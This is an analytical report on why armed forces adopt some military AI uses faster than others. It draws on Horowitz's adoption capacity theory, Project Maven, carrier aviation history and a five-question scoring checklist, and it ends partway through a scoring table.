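# Which military uses of AI will be adopted quickly and which will lag

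## What it means for an armed force to adopt AI

An armed force adopts artificial intelligence (AI) when it brings into regular use software that does work normally requiring human intelligence, such as recognizing a vehicle in a photograph or drafting a report. Officers have used computers to help them make decisions since the 1970s, and for decades some missiles have selected their own targets within limits that people set beforehand. Machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that programmers write by hand, has greatly widened the range of jobs that software can do. Armed forces have adopted these uses unevenly. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, found that American forces mostly used narrow applications that help people process data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, while drones still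 needed a lot of piloting. Political scientists and historians who study military innovation have long asked why forces adopt some new tools and neglect others, and their answers offer some guidance on which uses of AI will spread next.

### Invention, fielding, adoption and innovation

Invention is making something that works at all. Fielding is delivering a working system to units, whether or not they use it well. Adoption means that the intended units use the system regularly and have the training and procedures they need to do so. A military innovation is a significant change in how a force organizes and fights. A new technology may allow such a change but is not one itself.

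Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) began in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, shows that an armed force can field AI several years before using it widely and regularly. The deputy secretary of defense, Robert Work, wanted AI in real operations by the end of that year, and the team met the deadline by deploying its algorithms in Somalia. The special operators there disconnected the software because they found it useless. Early models mistook trees for people, rocks for buildings and a cloud for a school bus, the journalist Katrina Manson recalled in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). Her history of the project, the subject of Kraus (2026), *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, says the software in Somalia "may as well have been in a closet". The Maven team sent out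 experienced drone analysts to win users back, and during one live raid an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom the human screeners had missed. By the end of 2018 Maven had reached more than 60 sites, though many potential users were still reluctant. Kraus puts the breakthrough in 2022, when a US Army corps used the system to pass possible targets to Ukraine.

An armed force can also adopt a technology without innovating in how it uses it. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) uses the standard example, the aircraft carrier. The British navy, then the world's best operator of battleships, invented the carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch spotter aircraft for its battleships. The innovation came from the American and Japanese navies, which realized that a carrier could be a mobile airfield with its own striking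 power.

By this standard, Horowitz could find no military innovation built on AI in 2018. Eight years later, Steckler reaches a similar conclusion about the United States, arguing that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of American air strikes in Iran but did not change the nature of how the country fights. How much that conclusion matters depends on how large a change must be to count as significant, and scholars disagree about this. It is easier to establish whether a unit uses a system every week, which is one reason to forecast adoption and treat innovation as a separate question.

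### The families of military AI

Horowitz sorted military AI into software that directs machines, software that interprets information and software for command. A fourth category, office work, has since become hard to leave out because of language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to answer questions and write. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, treat office work as a separate category in their survey of military systems.

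Information processing turns raw sensor data into something an analyst can use. Much of it relies on image recognition. Developers show a neural network many labelled pictures until it can mark a tank or a person in new footage. Other programs handle speech and text. The company Primer markets one that filters the music and noise out of intercepted Russian audio, translates what remains and summarizes it in a few points.

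Staff and office work covers searching, drafting, summarizing and coding, and the AI used for it is mostly language models. The Pentagon's GAMECHANGER tool searches the department's policies and finds rules that duplicate or contradict one another. According to one official account, reading all those policies would be like reading *War and Peace* more than a hundred times. The German armed forces use a comparable product called iFinder. Maintenance is also support work, but it uses a different kind of software. The US Air Force's PANDA system applies machine learning to equipment data to predict which parts will fail.

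Steering vehicles and weapons requires onboard control software, usually image recognition combined with programs for navigation and flight. Developers train some of these programs by reinforcement learning, in which the software runs through enormous numbers of simulated trials and is rewarded for success. One use is terminal guidance, which lets a drone that has lost its radio link finish attacking a target its pilot chose. Another is in autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by a person. A third is crewed-uncrewed teaming, in which crewed aircraft or vehicles operate together with drones as one unit. The German firm Helsing has let its Centaur software fly a Gripen fighter in mock combat against a piloted one, with a human on board to supervise. A robot that a soldier drives by remote control does not count as AI in Horowitz's sense.

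Another kind of military AI recommends or makes command decisions. Nearly all the publicly known systems are decision support, meaning that they sort, rank or recommend while a person formally decides. Israel's Lavender uses phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address to score how likely individuals are to pose a threat, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. The Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, can develop courses of action and suggest which weapon to use on which target. Such systems combine image recognition and statistical ranking to produce a recommendation, and may include a language model that lets the officer question the results in plain English.

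A system can move from one use to another. Maven started as image recognition for drone video and by 2026 was helping staff officers plan strikes, so a forecast about "Maven" would be too vague to check. The stakes also change with the use. Wood and colleagues observe that the same recognition error matters far more in a system that nominates targets than in one that only prepares intelligence.

### Why AI resembles electricity more than a weapon

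Horowitz compares AI to electricity and the internal combustion engine, as does the defence analyst Paul Scharre, whom Wood and colleagues quote. Economists call these general-purpose technologies, meaning that they improve many activities and need complementary changes in each. A stealth bomber does one sort of job, and a historian can say when an air force first had a squadron of them. There is no single year in which an army adopted electricity, because it took up telegraphs, searchlights, radios and radar at different times, for different users and at different prices.

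AI applications can use almost the same technique but demand very different changes from the organizations that adopt them. An algorithm that tags holiday photographs does much the same task as one that tags trucks in drone footage. Horowitz points out that the Reaper, a large American armed drone, would look no different from outside if software flew it instead of a remote pilot. But an air force that made this change would have to decide what role its drone pilots should have, who is responsible for a mistaken strike, and how to test the aircraft before it carries weapons. It would not face these decisions if it only gave its analysts a better tool for tagging video.

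AI systems differ in their faults as much as in their costs. A face-recognition system may be less accurate for some ethnic groups than others, while a program that analyzes intercepted calls may misclassify a harmless local expression as a threat. Wood and colleagues conclude that people should debate specific systems and uses rather than "AI" as such. Forecasters have even more reason to be specific, because a single adoption rate for "military AI" would average a clerk's drafting tool with a drone that attacks on its own and describe neither.

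The rates at which an armed force adopts different uses of AI are related, because those uses draw on the same scarce engineers, badly organized data and purchasing offices. Steckler treats autonomous drones as a case study because software-only tools face the same obstacles, if less severely. A force that repairs its data or its contracting will probably speed up many uses together. The rates can still differ, so the order of adoption still needs explaining.

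### What a new system disturbs

American military planners use a standard list of what a force may have to change when it changes how it fights: doctrine, organization, training, equipment, leadership, personnel, facilities and policy.

- Doctrine is a force's official, taught account of how it fights. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which set out in 2023 to deliver thousands of expendable autonomous drones within two years, came with no new doctrine. Units got machines without guidance on how to employ them, Steckler reports.
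- Organization settles which unit owns a system and who commands it. American infantry brigades valued the Shadow reconnaissance drone. Helicopter units, to which the Army later gave it, saw "just a liability", in the words of a former operator.
- Training takes longer than deliveries suggest. One new US Army drone course lasts three weeks, while Ukrainian soldiers say that a pilot of small attack drones needs about three months to become minimally effective.
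- Equipment ("materiel" in American usage) includes the batteries, spare parts and launchers around the system. Catapults for larger drones in Ukraine break after roughly twenty launches.
- Leadership, which in the American list includes the education of officers, matters because a commander must know a system well enough to stake lives on it. In 2024 the captain of a US warship in action against Yemen's Houthi forces put off an AI-based software update, unsure about using it in combat.
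- Personnel means recruitment, job specialities and promotion. Horowitz expects AI for managing battles to require people who understand both operations and algorithms, and a career path that lets them rise.
- Facilities are the schools, ranges, workshops and bases. Ukraine has more than thirty drone training centres.
- Policy is the body of rules that govern what units may do. A Pentagon directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and Steckler notes that rules of engagement written for autonomous systems do not yet exist.

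An armed force can adopt a search tool for regulations with a short lesson and perhaps a security rule. Creating a brigade that fights mainly with drones requires changes under all eight headings, and those changes depend on one another.

An American armed robot called SWORDS illustrates that dependence. Three of them went to Iraq in 2007, each with a light machine gun that a soldier fired from a remote terminal. Senior officers thought them unsafe to send on missions and left them in fixed positions behind sandbags. Nobody had worked out tactics for armed ground robots, and an executive at the manufacturer told Magnuson, for *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight*, that nobody could until the Army had enough robots to train with. The robot also had faults, such as a turret that had moved without a command. Lieutenant Colonel Matt England, who wrote Army requirements for ground robots, gave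 both poor training and poor reliability as reasons for opposing the deployment. "Nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot," he said in AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*.

In the summer of 2025 a Ukrainian unit held an intersection for 45 days using a robot broadly similar in design to SWORDS, again a remote-controlled machine gun on a small vehicle, according to a corps spokesperson in Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026). Aerial drones watched the approaches and passed warnings to an operator some ten kilometres away. Ukrainian officers stressed that a drone pilot cannot run such a mission without separate training on ground robots. Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites the Ukrainian defence minister's figure of more than 7,000 ground-robot missions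 in one month, most likely a mix of supply runs, evacuations and attacks. Better hardware and a war for national survival also separate the Ukrainian case from SWORDS. Still, the Ukrainian unit had trained operators, supporting drones and a procedure that joined them, while the Americans in Iraq had only the robot. Because people steered both machines, the comparison also shows that a force can change how it fights with very little AI.

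### The forecasting question

This report is about which of the military uses of AI that work technically will become routine first, and in which armed forces. A system is in routine use, or fully adopted, when most of the intended units use it in ordinary operations, their people have trained on it and follow set procedures, and they keep using it after the first enthusiasts and the manufacturer's engineers have left. Contracts, deliveries, demonstrations and ministers' orders do not show that a system has been adopted in this sense.

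The prediction to test is that, within any one force, uses of AI with a good organizational fit will become routine before uses that need new doctrine, new units and new careers. Organizational fit is the degree to which a use serves tasks, careers and procedures that the force already has. The prediction derives from Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity, his term for the money and organizational flexibility a force needs to take up an innovation. It fails if a use that needs new units and careers becomes routine before well-fitting uses whose technology was equally ready, or if a well-fitting use that works and has funding goes unused for years.

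The condition about readiness matters because technology alone can produce the expected order of adoption. Small drones carry small computers, and Steckler reports that the best object-detection models for such devices perform roughly 30 percent worse than their laboratory versions. If autonomous drones arrive late for that reason, organizational fit does not explain the delay. The fairest evidence comes from cases where two forces, or two branches of one force, adopt the same technology at different speeds.

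Predictions about adoption can also be circular. Horowitz concedes that it is hard to measure how open an organization is to a technology until it has tried to adopt it. But an analyst who calls a technology a good fit only after it has spread has predicted nothing. Analysts have to judge fit before adoption, using facts such as whose job would change and who must approve it.

War makes the prediction harder to test. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an uncrewed system, and it has since done so in as little as two weeks. Steckler expects a total war to lower most barriers. But if war is accepted as the explanation whenever a disruptive use spreads quickly, the prediction can never fail. The stricter reading is that war shortens the delays but doesn't change the order of adoption. If the order reverses in forces at war, fit is a guide only to peacetime adoption,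 and a wartime forecast would have to start from what troops at the front need most.

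## Adoption capacity: money and organizational change

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) sets out adoption capacity theory, using historical cases from battleships to suicide bombing. In this theory, a state can adopt an innovation only if it can pay for the technology and its forces can change their recruiting, training and operations to suit it. The theory doesn't explain why a state would want an innovation in the first place, and critics have focused on that omission.

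### The two requirements

Horowitz calls the money an innovation requires its financial intensity. This depends mostly on the price of each unit, but also on whether the technology has civilian customers. Stealth aircraft have no civilian market, so a country without the technology has to pay for its entire development or steal the designs. Railways, by contrast, had paying customers from the start. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* recounts that demand for the fast shipping of goods helped dense rail networks grow around the world in the nineteenth century, which made it hard for any army to keep a lead in railways. AI falls somewhere between the two. Training a complex algorithm takes a lot of computing hardware, but the finished algorithm runs on much less and can spread like other software.

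The organizational requirement explains why forces with the same equipment can differ so much. Every mid-nineteenth-century European army had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time, but the Prussians were the first to combine them to move and concentrate troops quickly. Horowitz took the term organizational capital from business research, where it means the intangible strengths a firm draws on when its industry changes. In an armed force, these strengths lie in doctrine, education and training.

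How easily a force adopts new methods depends heavily on how it defines its critical task, which is what it believes it exists to do. Adoption is easier for forces that define the task broadly than for those that have confused it with a favourite method. Horowitz, in *Nonstate Actors and the Diffusion of Innovations*, gives the example of the US Army in Vietnam, whose commitment to overwhelming firepower led it to measure success by counting bodies and made it slow to learn counterinsurgency. Elites may also resist a technology that threatens their status. Fighter pilots have a motive to resist technology that makes their skills less relevant, and in the many air forces they run, they have the rank to do so effectively.

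Horowitz also looks at willingness to experiment, which he estimates from budgets, and at the age of the organization. Older organizations have more committees and more people who can veto a change. According to Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*, for states he counts age from the last change of regime or major defeat, presumably because either event can remove those people. The reviewer finds age the least convincing measure, since an organization may have survived because it adapted well.

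It is also hard to estimate how much organizational capital an innovation requires. Horowitz measures this by the organizational capital of the first force to adopt it. If that force was unusually flexible for unrelated reasons, the innovation will seem more demanding than it is.

### Speed of spread and who gains

The more money or organizational change an innovation requires, the more slowly it should spread and the fewer states should attempt it. Expensive innovations favour rich countries, but innovations that require reorganization can favour smaller, more nimble forces, because the leading powers have the most invested in the old way of fighting. The first force to reorganize should also keep its advantage for longer, since rivals can't simply buy the same change.

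Horowitz tested the theory on four historical cases that combine the two requirements in different ways. The outcomes in the table follow *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a review of the book in Strategic Studies Quarterly.

| Innovation | Money | Organizational change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier warfare | High | High | Most navies stayed out, and many bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to counter carriers |
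| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Many states able to build them relied on an alliance with the United States instead |
| Modern battleships | Medium | Medium | Newer naval powers such as Germany gained on Britain, having no old fleet to replace |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Al-Qaeda adopted it, while older groups such as the Provisional IRA did not |

Under this scheme, software that searches regulations would require little money and little organizational change. A force built around cheap autonomous drones would be classed with suicide bombing, because the machines cost little but the reorganization is large. The theory would then imply that rich, established armed forces have little advantage in adopting such a force.

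### The aircraft carrier

During the First World War, airmen used aircraft at sea for many purposes, including torpedo attacks on anchored ships and raids on submarine bases. Battleship admirals found aircraft most useful for spotting, which meant watching where shells fell and correcting the aim. Their guns could now hit targets so far away that observers on board could not see the shells land. The British navy built its first carriers with this experience fresh in mind.

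The first American carrier plans were based on the work of Stanley Goodall, a British naval engineer on loan to the US Navy in 1917. The first American carrier, USS Langley, entered service in 1922 with no major technical improvement on British designs, according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Incubate Innovation*. Better ships therefore cannot explain why the Americans later used carriers differently.

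A more likely explanation is that the navy lost the aviators who might have become its senior champions of air power. Britain merged its army and navy air services into the Royal Air Force in 1918, and the naval airmen who had experimented with strikes from carriers moved to the new service. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) explains that advancement there depended on belief in strategic bombing, and maritime flyers were not usually promoted quickly. The navy also lacked the money to replace four carriers built before anyone understood what sustained carrier operations required. The Royal Air Force, which competed with the navy for the same aircraft budget, consistently opposed letting carriers hold more planes.

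The US Navy kept its aviators and in 1921 created the Bureau of Aeronautics for them. Admiral William Moffett ran it until his death in 1933, long enough to protect promising officers and outlast early failures. Meanwhile, the Naval War College used the bureau's technical data to run war games with simulated carriers. The games suggested that carriers deliver their striking power in pulses, so the side that gets more aircraft into the air and strikes first has a large advantage. In 1925 Moffett gave command of the Langley to Captain Joseph Reeves, who had headed the college's tactics department, to test these ideas at sea. Reeves solved the practical problems of launching and landing more planes. In the same year Congress required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators, so an ambitious young officer could fly and still hope to command a ship.

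Even with these advantages, the change took about twenty years. Exercises between 1929 and 1931 convinced the fleet that its two large carriers were useful in several roles, though not yet as an independent striking force, partly because the bombs of the 1920s could not sink a major warship. Van Tol dates the mature concept, in which carriers independently attacked targets at sea and on land, to 1944. The Japanese navy also had a strong aviation department that trained and experimented hard. But the navy was committed to promoting its academy graduates as far as captain, which helped keep aviators under-represented across the service.

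Horowitz attributes the American and Japanese success to rising naval powers having less invested in the battleship. That explanation fits Japan better than the United States. *Midway Sheer Luck or Better Doctrine* treats the US Navy as the dominant force of its day and a rare example of such a force carrying out a revolutionary change. The bureau, the games and the careers law that Van Tol describes seem to explain more of the success than whether a power was rising or established.

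A more basic objection is that Britain may not have failed at all. *Military Innovation and Technological Determinism* (2020), by Kendrick Kuo, argues that Britain and the United States needed carriers to solve different problems. Britain had bases in the regions where it expected to fight, and it faced land-based enemy aircraft in the North Sea, the Mediterranean and the Far East. Kuo considers British carrier warfare a creative response to those conditions that was effective for the first couple of years of the Second World War. His argument weakens the carrier case as evidence that organizational habits hold back technology. However, Van Tol's account still shows that the Royal Navy had no good way to test alternatives, so it would have struggled to change its approach even if circumstances had required it.

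### Who makes a reluctant force change

When a technology does disrupt a military organization, someone has to overcome the opposition to it. Two classic books differ on who does this, and *Evolving towards military innovation* (Neads, Farrell and Galbreath, 2023) summarizes both. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that the push comes from political leaders outside the armed forces. Alarmed by a failure or a growing threat, they intervene and protect "maverick" officers whom their own service would otherwise ignore. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Stephen Rosen put more weight on senior officers inside the service. They build a coalition around a new idea of how to win, and they use their control over appointments and promotions to advance younger officers who practise the new methods.

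The two accounts also imply different speeds of change. A frightened government can reorganize a force within months, but a new promotion path takes effect only as junior officers rise to senior rank.

The American carrier story mostly supports Rosen, because Moffett and Reeves were insiders and careers were central to their work. But the law that secured those careers came from Congress, and political pressure from the air-power campaigner General Billy Mitchell and his congressional supporters also pushed the navy to put its ideas into practice at sea. In Britain, a government decision removed the aviators from the navy. Outside intervention seems to have helped when it gave specialists inside the service more authority and done harm when it took them away.

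On Posen's account, what ministers do after a military setback matters for AI adoption. Rosen emphasizes promotions, so on his view the important question about a new American body such as the Autonomous Warfare Command is whether its officers later reach the top of their services.

### What Horowitz predicted for AI in 2018

Horowitz applied the theory to AI with some caution, because he had designed it for mature innovations. Even so, the 2018 article ranks several uses by how hard they would be to adopt.

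Image recognition ranked as the easiest use to adopt, with Project Maven as the example. Software that goes through drone footage threatens no high-status job and doesn't change how a service operates. Business scholars call this a sustaining technology, as opposed to a disruptive one, because it improves what an organization already does. Similar commercial software also exists, although a military version needs extra protection against hacking and against enemies who try to fool it. Horowitz thought the best use of machine learning in the near and medium term might be to improve the aircraft, ships and vehicles that forces already had.

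Battle-management software, which would coordinate an operation at machine speed, looked much harder to adopt. It would need new specialities and career paths, and it has few civilian counterparts from which a force could borrow. For the same reason, rivals would find it difficult to copy, so the first force to master it could gain a lasting lead.

Military swarms of many cheap, coordinated drones had to keep working after an enemy shot some of them down, a technical problem that commercial swarms don't face. The organizational problem was at least as serious. A force that relied on swarms would spend less on small numbers of excellent crewed aircraft, and flying those aircraft might no longer lead to the highest ranks. Horowitz expected imitation to slow adoption further. Armed forces often copy the visible form of more powerful ones even when it doesn't suit them, as Theo Farrell found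 in a study of the Irish Army after independence. A small air force might keep buying crewed jets because the leading air forces fly them.

Autonomous combat aircraft had already met resistance. The US Navy's experimental X-47B drone could take off from and land on an aircraft carrier autonomously. The Navy chose not to fund an armed, stealthy successor and spent the money on the MQ-25, a drone that refuels crewed aircraft such as the F-35. An armed drone would have competed with crewed aircraft for missions, while the MQ-25 extends their range.

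The ranking is useful because Horowitz based it on features of each use that anyone could have examined in 2018. It is limited as a forecast because the article gives no dates and does not discuss the language models that staffs now use for office work. The X-47B decision came before the article, so it illustrates the argument but does not test it. A use that is easy in Horowitz's sense meets few organizational obstacles, but its adoption can still be slow for other reasons, as Maven's was while its early software worked poorly.

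### Suicide bombing and the question of motive

Horowitz uses suicide bombing to test a theory about armed forces. He defended this choice in an interview with CNAS (2010), an American think tank, on the grounds that terrorist groups also have budgets, hierarchies and people who can block a change. The case also separates the effects of money and organization unusually well. Horowitz cites an estimate of $150 for the cost of one bomb, so poverty could hardly stop a group from adopting the tactic. The organizational demands were heavy, because a group had to change how it recruited and trained, and it lost members with every attack. Al-Qaeda had money and committed followers, but still sent people to learn from the Lebanese group Hezbollah before its first major suicide attack in 1998.

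Horowitz analysed 233 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, of which 41 adopted suicide attacks. Among religiously motivated groups, very young ones were likely to adopt them, and older ones were much less likely to. He took this as evidence that established organizations find disruptive change harder.

Gilli and Gilli, in *The spread of military innovations*, re-examined the case and concluded that it does not support the theory. One of their objections is that Horowitz calculated a group's age by subtracting its founding year from 2006, whether or not the group still existed. A group that formed in 1983 and collapsed within a year therefore counted as 23 years old. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors’ Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, added that 18 of the 41 adopters formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those groups may have adopted because they were young and flexible,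 or because suicide attacks were already famous when they formed. Gilli and Gilli also used size to measure flexibility, since in business research the rigidity of established firms is often attributed to their size. Larger groups were no less likely to adopt, and in some tests they were more likely.

Gilli and Gilli's other objection, which matters more for forecasting, is that Horowitz assumed every group had reason to be interested in suicide attacks, and so treated any group that did not adopt them as unable to. They proposed that groups turn to the tactic when ordinary attacks fail against a well-protected enemy. They measured protection by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the opposing army, and found that groups facing more mechanized armies were more likely to adopt suicide attacks. Once they included this measure, the effect that Horowitz had attributed to organization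 was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models. They also found that about 77 percent of suicide attacks were on security or political targets, which are usually guarded.

Horowitz replied that size was irrelevant to the theory, which depended on whether a group had formed before or after the tactic first appeared in the early 1980s. He pointed out that most suicide attacks hit fixed sites such as police stations, and that the number of tanks a country has is a poor indicator of how well it guards those sites. Some targets, such as Israeli buses, had no serious protection.

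Gilli and Gilli make the stronger argument about age, because a group's founding date cannot distinguish the effect of its flexibility from that of the period in which it grew up. But their measure of protection is weak for the reason Horowitz gives. Neither side denies that organization matters in general, and in separate work Gilli and Gilli found that organizational difficulties hold back the spread of drone warfare. The dispute shows that non-adoption can result from lack of ability or lack of need, which is also Kuo's point about British carriers. An analyst who turns the theory into a checklist for AI therefore has to ask whether a force needs a system before asking whether the force could absorb it. Comparisons between two forces are also more reliable when both face a similar enemy.

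### Gradual agreement in the Australian Army

Posen and Rosen both assume that armed forces resist major change. Neads and colleagues think that officers can sometimes reach agreement through argument. In 2020 they interviewed 17 serving Australian Army officers and one defence civil servant about the use of AI in command and control, the work of planning, directing and supervising operations. They chose people from varied roles to hear a range of opinion. The army's research centre paid for part of the study.

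The officers disagreed about AI much as the older theories predict. Some hoped it would analyse terrain or speed up decisions. One dismissed it as "the latest thing people jump on". Others did not see how they could trust algorithms they didn't understand, or suspected that the army wanted to save money on personnel.

However, supporters and sceptics were drawing on the same experience. The army had been digitizing its headquarters for about two decades, with results that frustrated nearly everyone. One programme combined Israeli battle-management software with American communications equipment. Bandwidth was so limited that the display showed the positions of friendly units late and could mislead its users. Some officers ignored the system or switched it off. During a major exercise in 2017, the staff used it to brief the commander who had insisted on it, but not for their own work. Sceptics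 expected AI to disappoint in the same way. Supporters blamed the way the army had bought and introduced its equipment, and thought AI could correct some of the faults.

Both camps also wanted similar things from any new system. There was broad support for operating faster than an enemy and for the army's doctrine of letting junior commanders decide how to carry out their orders. Neads and colleagues call this an emerging consensus and see its influence in the army's next steps. In 2021, for example, the army announced work with Microsoft on software that turns spoken radio messages into text, which would extend the existing digital network to units that still relied on voice. Contact with the British and American armies, which had drawn similar lessons from their own digital systems, also encouraged this approach.

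The study is good evidence that officers judge AI by the last computer system the army gave them, a factor that adoption capacity theory overlooks. Its evidence for gradual innovation is weaker, because eighteen people cannot represent an officer corps and they mostly gave opinions on systems that did not yet exist. The radio software is also the sort of use that Horowitz would expect an army to accept easily, since it helps people do their current jobs.

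A harder test would be the army's concept of a "semi-autonomous combat team", an infantry company with enough robots and software to do the work of a battlegroup three or four times its size. Adopting it would affect how many soldiers the army needs and which officers get to command them. If the Australian Army adopted it through small, agreed steps, the older theories would have overestimated resistance. The team was still a proposal when Neads and colleagues did their interviews.

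## How to judge whether an AI use fits an existing organization

Horowitz's theory holds that armed forces adopt a technology more slowly when it is expensive or disrupts how they work. To forecast with this theory, analysts need questions they can answer before adoption begins. Research on military innovation suggests most of these questions but explains less about why AI suits some tasks better than others. Avi Goldfarb, who studies the economics of AI, and the political scientist Jon Lindsay offer an explanation for that difference between tasks.

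### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide decision-making into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean filling in missing information from available data, which includes recognizing an object in a picture as well as forecasting an event. Judgment means deciding how good or bad each possible outcome would be. Machine learning has made prediction much easier, but someone still has to make the judgments.

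Suppose software estimates a 90 percent chance that a truck is carrying missiles and a 10 percent chance that it is carrying civilians. An officer who weighed only expected gains against expected losses would strike only if the harm of killing the civilians were less than nine times the value of destroying the missiles. The software provides the probabilities, but that harm and that value depend on the aims of the war and on moral limits. The law may forbid the strike even if the expected gain is larger than the expected loss.

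A force can automate a decision more easily when someone can settle the judgment in advance and apply it to many cases. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's medical example, some diagnoses lead to one clear treatment, which a developer could write into the software. The right treatment for diabetes or depression varies from patient to patient, so a doctor has to judge each case. Good data also matter, because software can't make reliable predictions about situations its data don't cover, and an enemy who tampers with the data can make its predictions worse than useless.

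Logistics and administration have plentiful data and clear goals, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect full automation there first. "Anything that bureaucracies can do well, AI can probably help them to do better," they write. Intelligence and planning also have plentiful data, but the judgments are difficult, so software should assist people. Automation is risky when the goal is clear but the data are poor, because an autonomous weapon, for example, might pursue its goal efficiently and fire on the wrong people. People keep the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the judgments are difficult.

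In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay (2023) traces these differences to institutions. Commercial AI benefits from stable rules and many chances to learn, whereas wars are rare and unpredictable. He expects armed forces to use AI mostly in orderly settings, and to make their procedures more regular so that it can work. A force can therefore make a task easier to automate by reorganizing it, but adoption capacity theory predicts that reorganization will be slow.

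The argument has limits as a forecast. It identifies where machines have an advantage, but a force under pressure may automate a task that machines do badly. It also predates the wide use of language models, which can discuss values as fluently as facts, so a tired officer could let one make the judgment as well as the prediction. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, still maintains that data and human judgment become more valuable as prediction becomes easier. If so, uses that involve hard judgments will need better-educated people, which will make those uses harder for an organization to adopt.

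### Five questions

The checklist below combines Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument with Horowitz's theory. Nobody has validated it against a set of past cases, and weighting the questions equally is a guess. The scoring applies only if the force needs the use and the technology works well enough to be worth having. Each question gets 0, 1 or 2 points.

1. Does the use serve a task the unit already performs? It scores 2 if the same people do the same task with a better tool, 1 if the task remains but the way of doing it changes greatly, and 0 if the task is new.
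2. Does it leave careers and status intact? It scores 2 if no prestigious job loses importance, 1 if such jobs change, and 0 if the use threatens a route to senior command.
3. Is it cheap or commercially available? It scores 2 if the cost is small for the force's budget and most of the technology has civilian customers, 1 if only one of these is true, and 0 if neither is.
4. Are the data and the measure of success settled? It scores 2 for both, 1 for one of them and 0 for neither.
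5. Can the force add it without new doctrine or units? It scores 2 if ordinary training is enough, 1 if existing units need new procedures or specialists, and 0 if the force must write new doctrine or create new units.

### Finding objects in drone video

This use can be scored on what the Pentagon knew in 2017, when it started Project Maven.

The task score is 2. Teams of three analysts already searched the footage for activity and typed what they saw into spreadsheets, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017).

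Maven scores 2 on careers because watching video was not a route to high command. Allen (2017) expected the analysts to move to more valuable work once software did the counting, so the project would save little on salaries. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan told Defense One, in an interview carried by Government Executive, that the analysts were "excited", but he directed Maven and so was not a neutral source.

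Maven scores a 2 on cost. It cost about $70 million, a small sum for the Pentagon, and could build on commercial image recognition, which the project's leader, Colonel Drew Cukor, called "stunning" in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*.

This use scores 1 for data and success. The team had a list of 38 classes of object to find and wanted each analyst to do two or three times as much work. It had vast amounts of video, but almost none of it was ready for training. Allen reported that people had to label more than 150,000 images by hand for the first training sets.

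The software scores 2 on doctrine and units. The plan was to put it into existing intelligence projects. Cukor said that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon", so the rules for attacks could stay as they were.

Maven's total is 9 out of 10, partly because outside experts had advised the Pentagon to start with a narrow problem that had plenty of data and where occasional failures would not be disastrous. Maven is therefore a poor guide to how an average military AI project will fare. Even with this high score, the software took about five years to prove itself widely. The checklist measures resistance from the organization and doesn't predict technical errors, such as a model mistaking a cloud for a bus.

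### Replacing crewed helicopters

The second example is a US Army that replaces its crewed helicopters with autonomous aircraft, scored as of December 2026.

The task score is 1. The Army would still need to move soldiers and attack targets, but aviation units would no longer fly, which they see as their critical task.

The score for careers is 0 because pilots lead these units and their commanders have defended crewed aircraft before. In 2016 Major General Michael Lundy, who ran the Army's aviation centre, argued against buying many more drones. Steckler quotes him as saying, "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms."

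Cost scores 0. Shephard's *New US Army UH-60M Black Hawk order bridges uncertain path to MV-75* reports a $234 million order for 16 ordinary Black Hawks, about $15 million each. Converting existing aircraft might cost less. The manufacturer's upgrade plan, described in Aviation Week's *Sikorsky Outlines New Black Hawk Upgrade Plans*, includes autonomy software and would keep the helicopter in service past 2050. A cheap conversion could raise the score to 1.

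The score for data and success is 1. A safe flight is easy to recognize, and *Autonomous Black Hawk Demonstrates Obstacle Avoidance* (Ryan, 2026) reported tests in Tennessee in which a Black Hawk landed autonomously, followed the terrain and changed its mission on remote instructions. Data on landing under fire are much scarcer, and deciding whether to abandon a rescue is a hard judgment.

The pilotless aircraft scores 0 on doctrine and units because the Army would have to decide who commands it and who looks after wounded passengers on board. The Army seems to expect autonomous systems to need their own organization, since Aviation Week's *Debrief* reported that the Army had announced an autonomous warfare command and ordered the creation of autonomous units.

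The total is 2, or 3 if the conversion is cheap. Industry has meanwhile offered the Army something that would disrupt it less. In July 2026 the American company Anduril unveiled Thunder, an autonomous attack aircraft designed to fly alongside crewed attack helicopters (Simkins 2026, *Thunderstruck*; Novelly 2026, *Anduril pitches a robot wingman for US Army helicopters*). Pilots would keep their jobs and have another machine to direct.

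### Ranking the other uses

The table shows how the main uses covered in the rest of this report score on the same questions. Scores are for the US armed forces in peacetime unless otherwise noted, and the video score is for 2017.

| Use | Task | Careers | Cost | Data and success | Doctrine and units | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and checking software | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
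| Searching and drafting documents | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Finding objects in drone video | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Terminal guidance, in a force that already has drone pilots | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
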